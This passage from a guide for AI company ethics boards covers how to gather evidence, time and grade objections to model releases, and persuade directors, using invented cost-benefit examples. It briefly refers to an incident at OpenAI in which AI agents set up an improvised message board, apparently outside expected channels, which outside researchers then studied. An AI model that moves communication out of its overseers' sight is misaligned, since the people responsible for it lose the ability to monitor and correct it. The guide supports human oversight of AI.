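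Once the full response had begun, OpenAI's teams reported regularly to executive leadership. On 24 July, three days after the public disclosure, a spokesperson said the review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). That statement is about the investigation and does not show whether the committee had heard about what happened in May, June or early July. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed. The new escalation plan, as OpenAI describes it, does not specify how severe an incident must be before the directors have to be told, and an ethics board should ask for such a threshold.

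### Comparing sources of information

Management's reports are usually the most complete source on cost, schedule and customers, but also the most likely to favour going ahead. According to the Piedmont Exedra, former OpenAI director McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". An ethics board should still read these reports closely, because a risk that management admits against its own interest is probably real.

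Internal auditors have no stake in the launch, but they tend to follow an annual plan and review what has already happened, and few can judge whether a model is dangerous. Safety staff can judge this, but they may exaggerate hazards in their own specialty, since finding hazards is their job, or play them down if speaking up seems risky. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings expose the risks of self-policing. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissals, but employees may become more cautious about speaking up whichever side is right.

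A liaison who attends a project team's meetings on behalf of the ethics board will often hear of a plan before anyone writes it down. But the liaison may come to share the team's enthusiasm, and a team that resents the arrangement can hold the real discussion elsewhere. Moving liaisons to a new project every year or so limits the first problem but not the second.

Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for their careers, but the company normally decides what they can test and for how long, and their findings may not reach the ethics board. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour. Experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, also helped OpenAI's outside lawyers. Lawyers can often claim that work done for them is confidential, which may keep it from an ethics board as well as from a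 court. The ethics board should therefore ask, before the evaluators start, to receive a copy of their findings. OpenAI has backed a proposal to make third-party safety reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but this requirement would not by itself give an ethics board the results.

Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they found the facts separately. Suppose two sources each miss a serious flaw 30 percent of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 9 percent of the time, but if the second just repeats the first's test results, both miss it 30 percent of the time. The ethics board should trace each important claim back to the test log, contract or message it came from, and count reports that share an origin as one.

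The ethics board can also ask management and safety staff the same written question separately, such as what result would make them delay the release. Another easy check is to build a single timeline from every team's own records. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage would have learned about the message board from a timeline that included the observations from May and June.

For all of this, the ethics board needs a charter that gives it access to test logs, contracts and the incident register, lets it interview staff without their managers, and sets a deadline for answers. Not For Private Gain quotes Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that "many other times" its requests for information or more data had ended up delaying a model. His committee can halt a release, however. An ethics board without that power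 needs a rule that delays the launch by one day for each day an answer is late.

Management will object that this rule lets a slow or hostile ethics board block a product by continually asking questions. The directors can prevent that by keeping the right to end the delay if they give written reasons. Companies also have good grounds to restrict details of unfixed security flaws, so ethics board members may have to read some files in a secure room without taking copies.

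### A release 60 days away

Suppose management plans a 30 April 2027 release of an AI agent that can work unsupervised on customers' computer networks. Early tests put its hacking ability just below the company's danger threshold, close enough to meet the capability trigger.

| Date in 2027 | Days left | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 60 | Management refers the release, with its plan and test results so far |
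| 3 March | 58 | The ethics board sends one list of questions and requests for records |
| 15 March | 46 | Management delivers the evidence; an outside evaluator starts a two-week test |
| 29 March | 32 | The ethics board sends management a draft objection |
| 5 April | 25 | Management replies with corrections and any changes to the plan |
| 8 April | 22 | The ethics board votes and sends its objection to the risk committee, with copies to every director and the chief executive |
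| 15 April | 15 | The directors meet, partly without management |
| 22 April | 8 | Last day for the directors' written reply |
| 30 April | 0 | Planned release |

Showing management the draft before the directors see it gives management a week to prepare a defence or lobby individual directors. The benefit to the ethics board outweighs this risk, because management can point out factual errors that could discredit the whole objection if they were discovered in the directors' meeting. Management may also resolve the objection by changing the plan, perhaps limiting the first release to customers it has checked.

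The process takes 52 days from referral to the deadline for the directors' reply, which leaves eight days to spare. If management refers the plan only 30 days before launch and the process runs at the same pace, the reply could arrive as late as 22 days after launch. Halving every step would shorten the process to 26 days, but it would leave the outside evaluator only one week, the same time OpenAI's testers had for GPT-4o.

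The model may change during the sixty days. OpenAI notes in its technical report that much of a model's behaviour comes from post-training, a late stage of development, so results from mid-March may not describe the version released at the end of April. The referral should identify the exact version under review. If engineers retrain the model after 15 March, they should repeat the tests most relevant to the objection and send the results to the ethics board before the directors meet.

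## Choosing which decisions to contest

A full objection takes nearly two months and uses up some of the directors' patience, so an ethics board can't contest every plan that meets a referral trigger. It also shouldn't, because if it objects to everything, the directors will know its recommendation before they read the objection and will learn nothing from it about the plan.

### How much the directors learn from an objection

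Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a decision is bad once the ethics board has objected to it. In an invented example, management refers 100 decisions to the ethics board, and 10 of them are bad, meaning they will do serious harm if the company goes ahead. The ethics board objects to 80 percent of the bad decisions, or 8. It also objects to some of the 90 acceptable ones, and that share is its false alarm rate.

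Suppose 10 of 100 decisions are bad and an ethics board objects to 8 of them. A selective board that also objects to 10 percent of the 90 acceptable decisions makes 17 objections, so a decision it objects to has a 47 percent chance of being bad. An anxious board that objects to 50 percent of the acceptable decisions makes 53 objections, and the chance falls to 15 percent. That is not much above the 10 percent the directors could have assumed without consulting the ethics board.

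In general, if b is the share of referred decisions that are bad, h the share of bad decisions that draw an objection, and f the false alarm rate:

> chance that a contested decision is bad = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The absence of an objection is also evidence about a decision. When the selective ethics board does not object, 2 in 83 decisions are bad (2.4 percent), compared with 2 in 47 (4.3 percent) for the anxious board.

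The formula also shows that broad referral triggers can make objections less reliable. If the triggers brought in so many harmless plans that only 2 percent of referred decisions were bad, the selective ethics board's objections would be right 14 percent of the time instead of 47, even though its judgement had not changed. An ethics board that wins broader triggers therefore has to be more selective about what it contests.

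### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay pays when

> chance of harm × share of the harm averted × size of the harm > cost of the delay

Suppose a bad decision does $1 billion of harm, and a delay costs $150 million but averts 60 percent of that harm by giving engineers time to fix some of the flaws. Delaying a bad decision prevents $600 million of harm, so a delay is worth its cost only if the chance of harm exceeds 150/600, or 25 percent. That chance is 47 percent when the selective ethics board objects and 15 percent when the anxious one does, so only the selective board should persuade the directors.

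Over 100 decisions, directors who heed either ethics board avert eight harms of $600 million each, or $4.8 billion in total. Heeding the selective board causes 17 delays, which cost $2.55 billion in total, compared with 53 delays and $7.95 billion for the anxious board.

| Ethics board | Objections | Chance that a contested decision is bad | Result of heeding every objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 17 | 47% | Gain of $2.25 billion |
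| Anxious | 53 | 15% | Loss of $3.15 billion |
| Objects to everything | 100 | 10% | Loss of $9 billion |

The $150 million is invented but plausible for a large AI company. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). At that rate, losing 3 percent of revenue during a 60-day delay would cost the company about $160 million. In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warns investors that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, which is harder to price.

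The case for being selective weakens as the possible harm grows. With the other figures unchanged, the anxious ethics board's objections become worth heeding once a bad decision does more than about $1.7 billion of harm. Above $2.5 billion, a company with no advice from an ethics board would do better to delay every referred decision than to go ahead. Above roughly $10 billion, delay is the better choice even when the selective ethics board doesn't object.

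Volcano forecasting is a real case where many false alarms can be worthwhile. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cost-loss calculation to five volcanoes. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption in 2014 killed 63 people, it estimates that acting on forecasts would have cut losses by about 90 percent despite 40 false alarms. The estimate rests on a single eruption and assumes that officials would have acted each time. A false alarm there meant little more than closing hiking trails. For Whakaari in New Zealand, the model assigns a cost of $500,000 to a false alarm and $20 million to a missed catastrophic eruption, a ratio of one to forty. In the invented AI example, a delay costs $150 million and the harm costs $1 billion, a ratio of about one to seven, so the ethics board can justify far fewer false alarms.

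### Harm that falls on other people

The calculation so far includes everybody's losses. Suppose the company bears only 20 percent of the harm, and its directors count only the company's losses. Delaying a bad decision then saves the company 20 percent of $600 million, or $120 million, but costs it $150 million. The threshold probability becomes 150/120, or 125 percent. Since no probability exceeds 100 percent, no evidence that harm is likely can persuade these directors to delay. Even if the ethics board proved that the harm was certain, the company would be $30 million better off without the delay.

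Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In this example, even certain harm would justify a delay only if the company bore more than 25 percent of it. For an objection from the selective ethics board to justify a delay, the company would have to bear more than 53 percent.

There is little good evidence that public outrage fills the gap by punishing the company. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) studied British companies whose regulators announced an investigation only when it had ended, together with the penalty. This let them separate the fine from the damage to reputation. When a company had harmed its customers or investors, its reputational loss on the stock market was almost nine times the fine. When it had harmed third parties, who did not trade with it, the announcement had no effect on the share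 price. After exclusions, the study covered only around 40 of 341 cases, all of them financial, but pollution shows a similar pattern. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss was reputational. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data added and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

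A company that harms strangers therefore seems to pay roughly what courts and regulators make it pay. AI companies could be an exception, because customers may see a disaster elsewhere as a sign that the product they use is unsafe too.

Courts can't collect more than a company has. A company able to pay $200 billion would bear at most 20 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, however strict the law. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* starts from the standard result that those who cannot pay in full take too little care. They sometimes take too much, but not when precaution reduces the size of the harm but not its probability, as limiting the number of customers often does.

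Insurance could in principle help, because an insurer that charged careless companies more would make them bear some of the losses they cause outsiders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but that catastrophic risks "are another story". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover such an incident. OpenAI has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurance can also make things worse if the insurer cannot see how careful the company is, since the company then pays the same premium whether or not it is careful.

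An ethics board that relies on information alone can change only one term of the inequality, the directors' estimate of the chance of harm. That is enough if the directors already count harm to outsiders, as many people do and as directors of a public benefit corporation must to some extent. Otherwise the ethics board has to change the other terms. It can propose a cheaper remedy than delay, or show that the failure would also hurt customers, which directors have a financial reason to avoid. It can also invoke legal duties and penalties that increase the company's share of the loss. But if the ethics board always argues from harm to customers, a plan that endangers only outsiders will look harmless.

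The ethics board can find out whether evidence of risk could persuade the directors by asking them, before they consider any particular plan, how likely a given harm would have to be for them to accept a 60-day delay. If they can't name a figure below 100 percent, another round of tests would waste money.

### Advice from someone with different interests

Directors may also doubt what the ethics board tells them, because they expect it to want more caution than they do. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows the facts and a listener who makes the decision but has somewhat different interests. Talking costs the adviser nothing, and the listener cannot check what the adviser says. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing approach alone, the adviser never reveals the exact facts. The adviser reveals only which of several ranges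 they fall in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

A simple numerical example shows why. Suppose a plan's risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The directors want a level of precaution equal to the risk, the ethics board wants 10 points more, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the chosen level and the one it prefers. If the directors believed exact figures, the ethics board would report 40 when the risk was 30. The directors would learn to subtract 10, the ethics board would add more, and exact figures would soon be worthless.

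The ethics board can still credibly send one of two messages, "low" for risks below 30 and "high" for risks above it. The directors respond with precautions of 15 and 65, the averages of the two ranges. At a risk of exactly 30, the ethics board wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If it wanted only 2 points more precaution than the directors, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted 25 points more, its messages would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel prove, under some further assumptions, that the best available equilibrium becomes more useful to the listener as the two sides' interests become more similar.

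Their model leaves out evidence the directors can check, which is an ethics board's best resource. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with an older one, in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Directors who know that a test took place can then treat a missing result as a bad sign, whether the ethics board or management left it out. An ethics board should therefore prefer to contest decisions where it has a log, a contract or a repeatable test, even if a different plan worries it more. As a result, harms that are hard to document, such as a gradual change in the company's purpose after a merger, get less attention than they deserve. Checkable evidence also only makes the ethics board believable, and does not change a threshold of 125 percent.

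### Discounting honest advice

People also undervalue advice from those who have no reason to mislead them. In the usual experiment, a participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises their own. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a percentage of the original gap between the two. It is 0 percent for someone who ignores the adviser and 100 percent for someone who adopts the adviser's figure. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 sets of data with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 39 percent. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, the best weight is 50 percent.

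Suppose a director starts with a 10 percent estimate of harm, and the ethics board correctly puts it at 47 percent. If the director moves 39 percent of the way toward the ethics board's estimate, the director reaches 24 percent, just under the 25 percent that would justify a delay. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 48 percent of the way when experimenters described the adviser in ways that suggested high quality, which would bring the director to 28 percent. An ethics board's reputation could therefore determine whether the director sees a delay as justified, even if the facts are the same. The adviser's actual accuracy had no separate effect after accounting for perceived quality, though the researchers could code only about a third of the results for accuracy.

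These experiments differ greatly from a directors' meeting. Most participants dealt with an anonymous adviser through a computer, and the analysis left out group decisions. The true weight may also be lower than estimated, because unpublished studies may be missing.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that people gave their own judgement too much weight even when told how accurate they and their adviser were. The 89 participants judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with help from seven artificial advisers of differing skill, and missed the largest gains in accuracy with the better advisers. In three experiments, Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, found that people discounted advice less when they were less confident in their first answer or trusted the adviser more. Another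 explanation, discussed in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, is that people anchor on their first estimate, and know their own reasons but not the adviser's. This gives an ethics board reason to contest a plan before the directors have formed a view of it, and to give its reasons along with its conclusion.

False alarms may further reduce the weight of advice. Engineers often set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation to avoid missing anything, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators respond more slowly or less often after repeated false alarms. But this "cry wolf" effect is not universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving experiments in which people complied about equally at different false alarm rates. Ardid and colleagues point out that people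 still evacuate for tsunami warnings, most of which prove false, and suggest that trust in the institution matters more than the number of alarms. An ethics board probably has less of that trust than a tsunami warning centre.

### Catastrophes without a track record

A sceptical director could object that these percentages depend on a record of past decisions, and the worst AI disasters have not happened yet. EconoFact, an economics website, reports that insurers also lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Successful objections are also hard to identify, because if the company delays a dangerous release and fixes it, nobody sees the harm and the objection looks like a false alarm.

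This is a good objection to quoting a precise probability of catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ignore the ethics board, because the directors can limit the share of its objections that could be right by counting them. If 10 decisions in 100 are bad and the ethics board objects to 53, at most 10 of those objections, or 19 percent, can be right. That is below the 25 percent threshold, so the directors can dismiss the anxious ethics board without knowing how many bad decisions it catches. With 17 objections, the limit is 59 percent. If one decision in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, an ethics board that objects to 300 of the 1,000 can be right at most 0.3 percent of the time, while one that objects to 20 could be right up to 5 percent of the time. The share of bad decisions is still a guess, but the directors can try several values and see whether their answer changes.

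The ethics board can also build a track record by predicting smaller events, such as the AI agents' improvised message board at OpenAI. It can write down predictions such as "an outside tester will defeat this safeguard within two weeks" and later report how many came true. Being good at predicting small failures may not make the ethics board good at predicting very large ones, but directors have little reason to trust its larger predictions if it can't predict small failures.

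Pooling records across companies might also help. When Ardid and colleagues compared forecasting models at three volcanoes, the one trained on data from other volcanoes saved more money than the one tailored to each site. But AI companies rarely share their failures, and their products may differ from each other more than volcanoes do. For sites with few recorded eruptions, Ardid and colleagues advise starting with a warning threshold that gives good results under a wide range of assumptions, then adjusting it as outcomes come in.

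For extreme harms, the directors may not need a precise probability. If the harm were $100 billion and the other figures stayed the same, a delay would be worth its cost at any chance above 0.25 percent, whether the true figure was 1 percent or 10. But anyone can make up a large enough number, so the ethics board should use this argument only when it can describe, step by step, how the plan would lead to the harm, and has evidence for at least some of the steps.

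### A graded scale

The ethics board can choose among four grades of response, not just silence or a demand for delay. The costs and effects given here are again invented, for a plan that might do $1 billion of harm.

| Grade | What the ethics board asks for | Cost | Harm averted | Best when the chance of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | The directors record the concern and watch for named warning signs | Almost none | Little | Under 7% |
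| Condition | A limited change, such as selling only to customers the company has checked | $20 million | 30% | 7% to 43% |
| Delay | No release until the model passes a named test | $150 million | 60% | 43% to 63% |
| Opposition | The company drops the plan | $400 million | 100% | Over 63% |

Delay now requires a 43 percent chance of harm instead of 25 because it has to be better than both the condition and doing nothing. It averts $300 million more harm than the condition and costs $130 million more, so the break-even chance is 130/300, or 43 percent. With a 47 percent chance of harm, the selective ethics board is barely justified in asking for a delay. With a 15 percent chance, the anxious board could still do some good by asking for conditions.

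Conditions can also appeal to directors who count only the company's losses. If the company bears 20 percent of the harm, this condition costs it $20 million and saves it $60 million on a bad decision, so the condition is worth its cost to the company when the chance of harm is above 33 percent. Directors whom no evidence could persuade to delay should therefore accept a condition from the selective ethics board. But the condition averts only half as much harm as a delay, and an ethics board that only asks for what these directors will accept is in effect letting them decide its advice. The ethics board should state the grade it thinks right and offer the condition as a fallback.

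Each grade should require stronger evidence than the one below it. A note, which the directors need not formally answer, needs only a plausible account of how harm could happen. A condition should rest on a test result or a similar incident elsewhere. A delay needs a failure that testers can reproduce and engineers have some prospect of fixing. Opposition suits harm that is severe and hard to reverse, such as harm from publishing a dangerous model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy. Without rules like these, an ethics board whose notes go unread will inflate its grades by calling those notes conditions. In the numerical version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the ethics board can credibly communicate four grades through words alone only if it wants at most about 4 points more precaution than the directors do.

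Graded warnings also help the ethics board stay credible when the harm it warned about doesn't happen. According to Ardid and colleagues, people stop complying fastest when they treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction and the prediction fails. Fire-danger ratings avoid this by signalling heightened risk without implying that a fire is imminent. Similarly, if a company meets a condition and nothing bad happens, the ethics board hasn't been proved wrong, and the directors have given up $20 million rather than a product.

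For mergers and large investments, the ethics board may have to rule out asking for a delay, which prevents little harm when engineers have no flaw to fix in the meantime. The board would then choose between opposing the deal and asking for a condition that the new owner cannot later remove.

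## Making the case to the directors

Once an ethics board has chosen which decision to contest and which grade of response to use, it has to persuade directors who may spend half an hour on the subject. Under the sixty-day schedule, they receive the objection a week before they meet. Some will read it on the way to the meeting, so it should fit on one page, with the test reports attached.

### The parts of a written objection

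An objection should open by stating exactly which version of which model would be released, to whom, and on what date. Otherwise management can change a detail and tell the directors that the objection concerns an old plan. The objection should then explain who would be harmed, how, and roughly how likely and how large the harm is. Describing one harm step by step usually works better than listing six, because critics will attack the weakest item on the list.

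Next, the objection should present the evidence, including its gaps. Management will point out the gaps anyway, and directors who hear of one from management first will wonder what else the ethics board left out. The objection should then give management's best argument for going ahead, in words management would accept. The ethics board can check the wording when it shows management the draft. The directors will hear this argument at the meeting in any case, so it should get about a tenth of the page even though it helps the other side.

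The ethics board should then list the alternatives and the cost of each. Its request should be a sentence that the directors could adopt as a resolution without editing. "Take safety seriously" is useless as a request because no director would vote against it and engineers couldn't act on it.

The objection should end by stating what would change the ethics board's mind, preferably a numerical test result. This reassures directors who suspect that the ethics board will always find another reason to object. It also commits the ethics board to withdrawing the objection if the model passes. If the members can't agree on any result that would satisfy them, they probably object to the product on principle and should say so to the directors.

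### Why an alternative is easier to accept than a refusal

Directors who reject a plan outright have to overrule a chief executive they chose and give up all the plan's revenue. If the ethics board proposes an alternative, they can approve a changed plan, which the chief executive can then present as an improvement. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) note that moral objection, unlike most ways of speaking up at work, appeals openly to ethical principles and isn't necessarily constructive. An ethics board can object on principle and also offer a constructive alternative.

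People in charge often dislike hearing that their plan has problems. Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gave teams of four students a supply-chain problem to solve. The team leaders often reacted badly to challenges, even ones that pointed to a better course, according to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013). Directors seldom write the plan themselves, so they may be less defensive than the chief executive. No experiment seems to have compared refusing a plan with proposing an alternative in front of real directors, and the argument for alternatives rests mainly on their lower cost.

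A staged release starts with a few customers and expands if nothing goes wrong. It suits harms that show up early and on a small scale, but offers little protection against a single catastrophe. The company also has to decide beforehand what would stop the expansion, or the second stage will follow the first regardless of the results. Added safeguards are often cheaper, but the ethics board should ask for proof that they work, because management can install a filter in a week without testing it.

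A delay should end when the model passes a named test. If it ends on a fixed date, engineers can wait it out without fixing anything, and a delay with no end condition amounts to a refusal. Outside review is probably the easiest alternative for directors to accept, because it postpones the argument. But the review is of little use if management picks the reviewers or releases the model before they finish.

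Some plans, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, have no acceptable version, and the ethics board would mislead the directors by offering a compromise. For other plans, one recommended option and one fallback are enough. If the ethics board offers five options, the directors can pick the weakest and feel that they have followed its advice.

### Moral arguments and business arguments

Management scholars call drawing senior managers' attention to a concern "issue selling." In a 2001 study, Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and two colleagues collected 82 accounts of successful and failed attempts from 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the managers packaged an issue (for example, as a business plan), involved colleagues and superiors, and paid attention to timing and formal channels. Successful sellers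 broke complex issues into pieces, introduced them slowly and toned down radical ideas.

The managers were recalling their own efforts at a single hospital, and people who tone down a proposal may succeed more often simply because they ask for less. Toning down doesn't help an ethics board if a necessary delay becomes only a note. The board can more safely copy how the managers prepared, which was to work out who might object, what kind of data senior people used and which strategic problems already occupied them. In *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), middle managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good opportunity.

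An ethics board also has to decide whether to argue that a release is wrong or that it is bad for business. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, studied this choice for causes such as protecting the environment, using three surveys and an experiment. A press release from the American Psychological Association, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), describes the survey samples. In one survey, 141 working adults described their own attempts to promote such causes at work. In the other two, which covered 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers, the employee described the argument and the manager reported the response.

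In all three surveys, moral language worked best when employees tied it to the company's values or mission. In the survey of 88 pairs, economic language and moral language without that tie were both less effective. Mayer and colleagues found that the approach worked because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because it made them want to do good.

In the experiment, by contrast, participants found the business argument more persuasive than the moral one. These 170 adults had been asked to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. Mayer suspects that they answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. That may be right, but this was the only one of the four studies in which the researchers controlled the argument. In the surveys, employees may have used moral language mostly with managers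 who already agreed with them. All four studies were also about persuading companies to take up a cause, which is easier than persuading them to give up a product.

A meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, which covers behaviour such as recycling and vaccination, supports moral appeals somewhat more generally. University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026) reports a small positive effect on average. Appeals worked better when they stressed that not complying is wrong or mentioned what most others do, and worse when the language was pushy. Xu and colleagues found no condition in which moral appeals backfired on average, but Mayer warns that they might if they are unconnected to the company's values. An ethics board can take account of both the meta-analysis and Mayer's warning by quoting the company's own mission, describing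 the harm plainly, giving the cost in dollars and leaving out the word "must".

After the directors agree to a condition, somebody still has to carry it out. *What constitutes bottom-up change success* (Lam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined 105 studies, with 33,186 participants, on people who try to change an organisation from below. It separated endorsement, a favourable attitude to the change, from implementation. People's abilities and relationships both predicted endorsement, but relationships were the dominant predictor of implementation. Rank, education and work experience were weaker predictors. An ethics board should therefore talk to the engineers who would run a new test before it asks the directors to order one.

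### Real dissent and assigned dissent

Directors sometimes ask a colleague to play devil's advocate, which means arguing against the plan whatever the colleague thinks of it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in which she compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. In the first, people in groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed compensation for an injury by computer. All of them favoured a low sum. They read scripted arguments that supposedly came from the others, and in some groups one person argued for a high sum. Participants were told either that this person believed the argument or that the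 experimenter had assigned it, but the wording was the same in both cases. Those who thought the dissent was real produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons why they had been right.

In the second experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. A confederate of the researchers argued from a script, either as a real dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only real dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, and even the devil's advocate known to agree with the assigned position had no significant effect.

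These results fit with Schwenk's if a devil's advocate is better than no opposition but worse than a real opponent. But Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and people can think in a more balanced way and still make a bad decision. The safest reading is that ethics board members should say plainly that they hold the views they argue for. The chair of the meeting shouldn't introduce them as "the other side", because that makes a sincere objection sound like an assigned one.

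Being outnumbered also puts dissenters at a disadvantage. In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues synthesised 97 laboratory experiments on opinion minorities. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, report that listeners seemed to want to set themselves apart from minorities and align themselves with majorities. Listeners agreed with a minority less on direct measures than on more indirect ones. A director who rejects an objection in the meeting may therefore still become more cautious about related plans. But definitions of a minority in this research often exclude people with special competence or status, so an ethics board with recognised experts should do better than these experiments suggest, though one that the directors regard as a group of activists may not.

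Recent experiments have used AI to supply the dissent. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people were put into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and told that the seniors would decide part of the junior's pay. An AI system posted a counterargument after every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.3 to 5.9. The juniors' feeling of safety rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but that change could be due to chance. These ratings measure how people felt, so they don't show that the groups made better decisions.

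*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 96 people, that added a private channel. The junior member could use it to send a dissenting view to the AI system, which reworded the view and posted it as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Passing on a nervous colleague's view anonymously could have the same effect, so an ethics board's chair should ask the colleague first.

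None of these studies tested directors. The participants in the 2025 experiment had 2.2 years of professional experience on average, and many other experiments on dissent used students. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) came closer by testing fast-advancing middle managers. Unlike student participants, who are usually strangers making a single decision without consequences, directors have known each other for years, owe legal duties, and must keep working with the chief executive. They probably feel more pressure to agree, and their experience may make them harder to sway with wording alone. The managers in Dutton's and Mayer's studies faced real decisions at work, but those studies can't separate the effect of an argument from that of a receptive boss.

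### Before the meeting

In the week before the meeting, the ethics board's chair should offer a short call to each independent director, meaning one who neither works for the company nor has close business ties to it. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began. This is a reason to let directors form their views separately.

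A call can also help the ethics board find one director willing to ask the first hard question. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenger, even one who is wrong, frees others to speak.

Telling directors in advance that an objection is coming may harden their support for the decision. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which reports two meta-analyses of earlier experiments, found that warning people of a persuasive appeal strengthened their existing views when the topic mattered to them and concerned immediate outcomes. Both conditions apply to directors three weeks from a major launch. The chair should therefore send the evidence along with the notice of the objection, and use the call to answer questions. Every director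 should get the same documents, and the chief executive should know about the calls.

### In the meeting

The ethics board's chair can present the objection in five minutes, because the directors already have the page. Management should reply while the chair is still in the room, so that both can correct factual errors. In the session without management that follows, a director can ask whether anyone pressed the ethics board to soften its wording, or which of management's answers its members don't believe. Nemeth and Cynthia Chiles found that dissenters are more effective when they are consistent and deliberate, according to the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *Breaking Conformity*. The chair should therefore keep to the request written on the page, even if a friendly director offers a vague compromise.

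Somebody will probably say that a rival is about to release a similar product anyway. This is sometimes true, and the ethics board can include it in its calculation. In the earlier example, a $150 million delay averts $600 million of harm. If there is a 20 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm during the delay, the delay averts $480 million on average, and the chance of harm needed to justify it rises from 25 to 31 percent. If the chance that a rival will cause the harm is 50 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

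The claim can therefore defeat a request for delay, but only if the rival is likely to act soon and its product would do the same damage in place of this one. If the two agents have different flaws, each can cause harm, and a second release adds to the total. The ethics board should ask which rival management means, what evidence it has of the date, and how many customers would leave. The rival's management may be making the same claim about this company to its own directors. The claim is also weaker against a cheap condition than against a delay. If the rival's chance is 50 percent, the $20 million condition is still worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 13 percent.

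The chair should report a split vote as a count, because the margin indicates how likely the plan is to be bad. If members object to 70 percent of bad plans and 30 percent of acceptable ones, as in the earlier voting example, each vote for the objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. If 10 percent of plans are bad, a vote of 5 to 3 gives a 38 percent chance that this one is bad, 6 to 2 gives 77 percent, and 8 to 0 gives 99 percent. Real members read the same reports and influence each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. But a chair who reports a 5 to 3 vote as "the view of the ethics board" still hides from the directors that the objection is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one.

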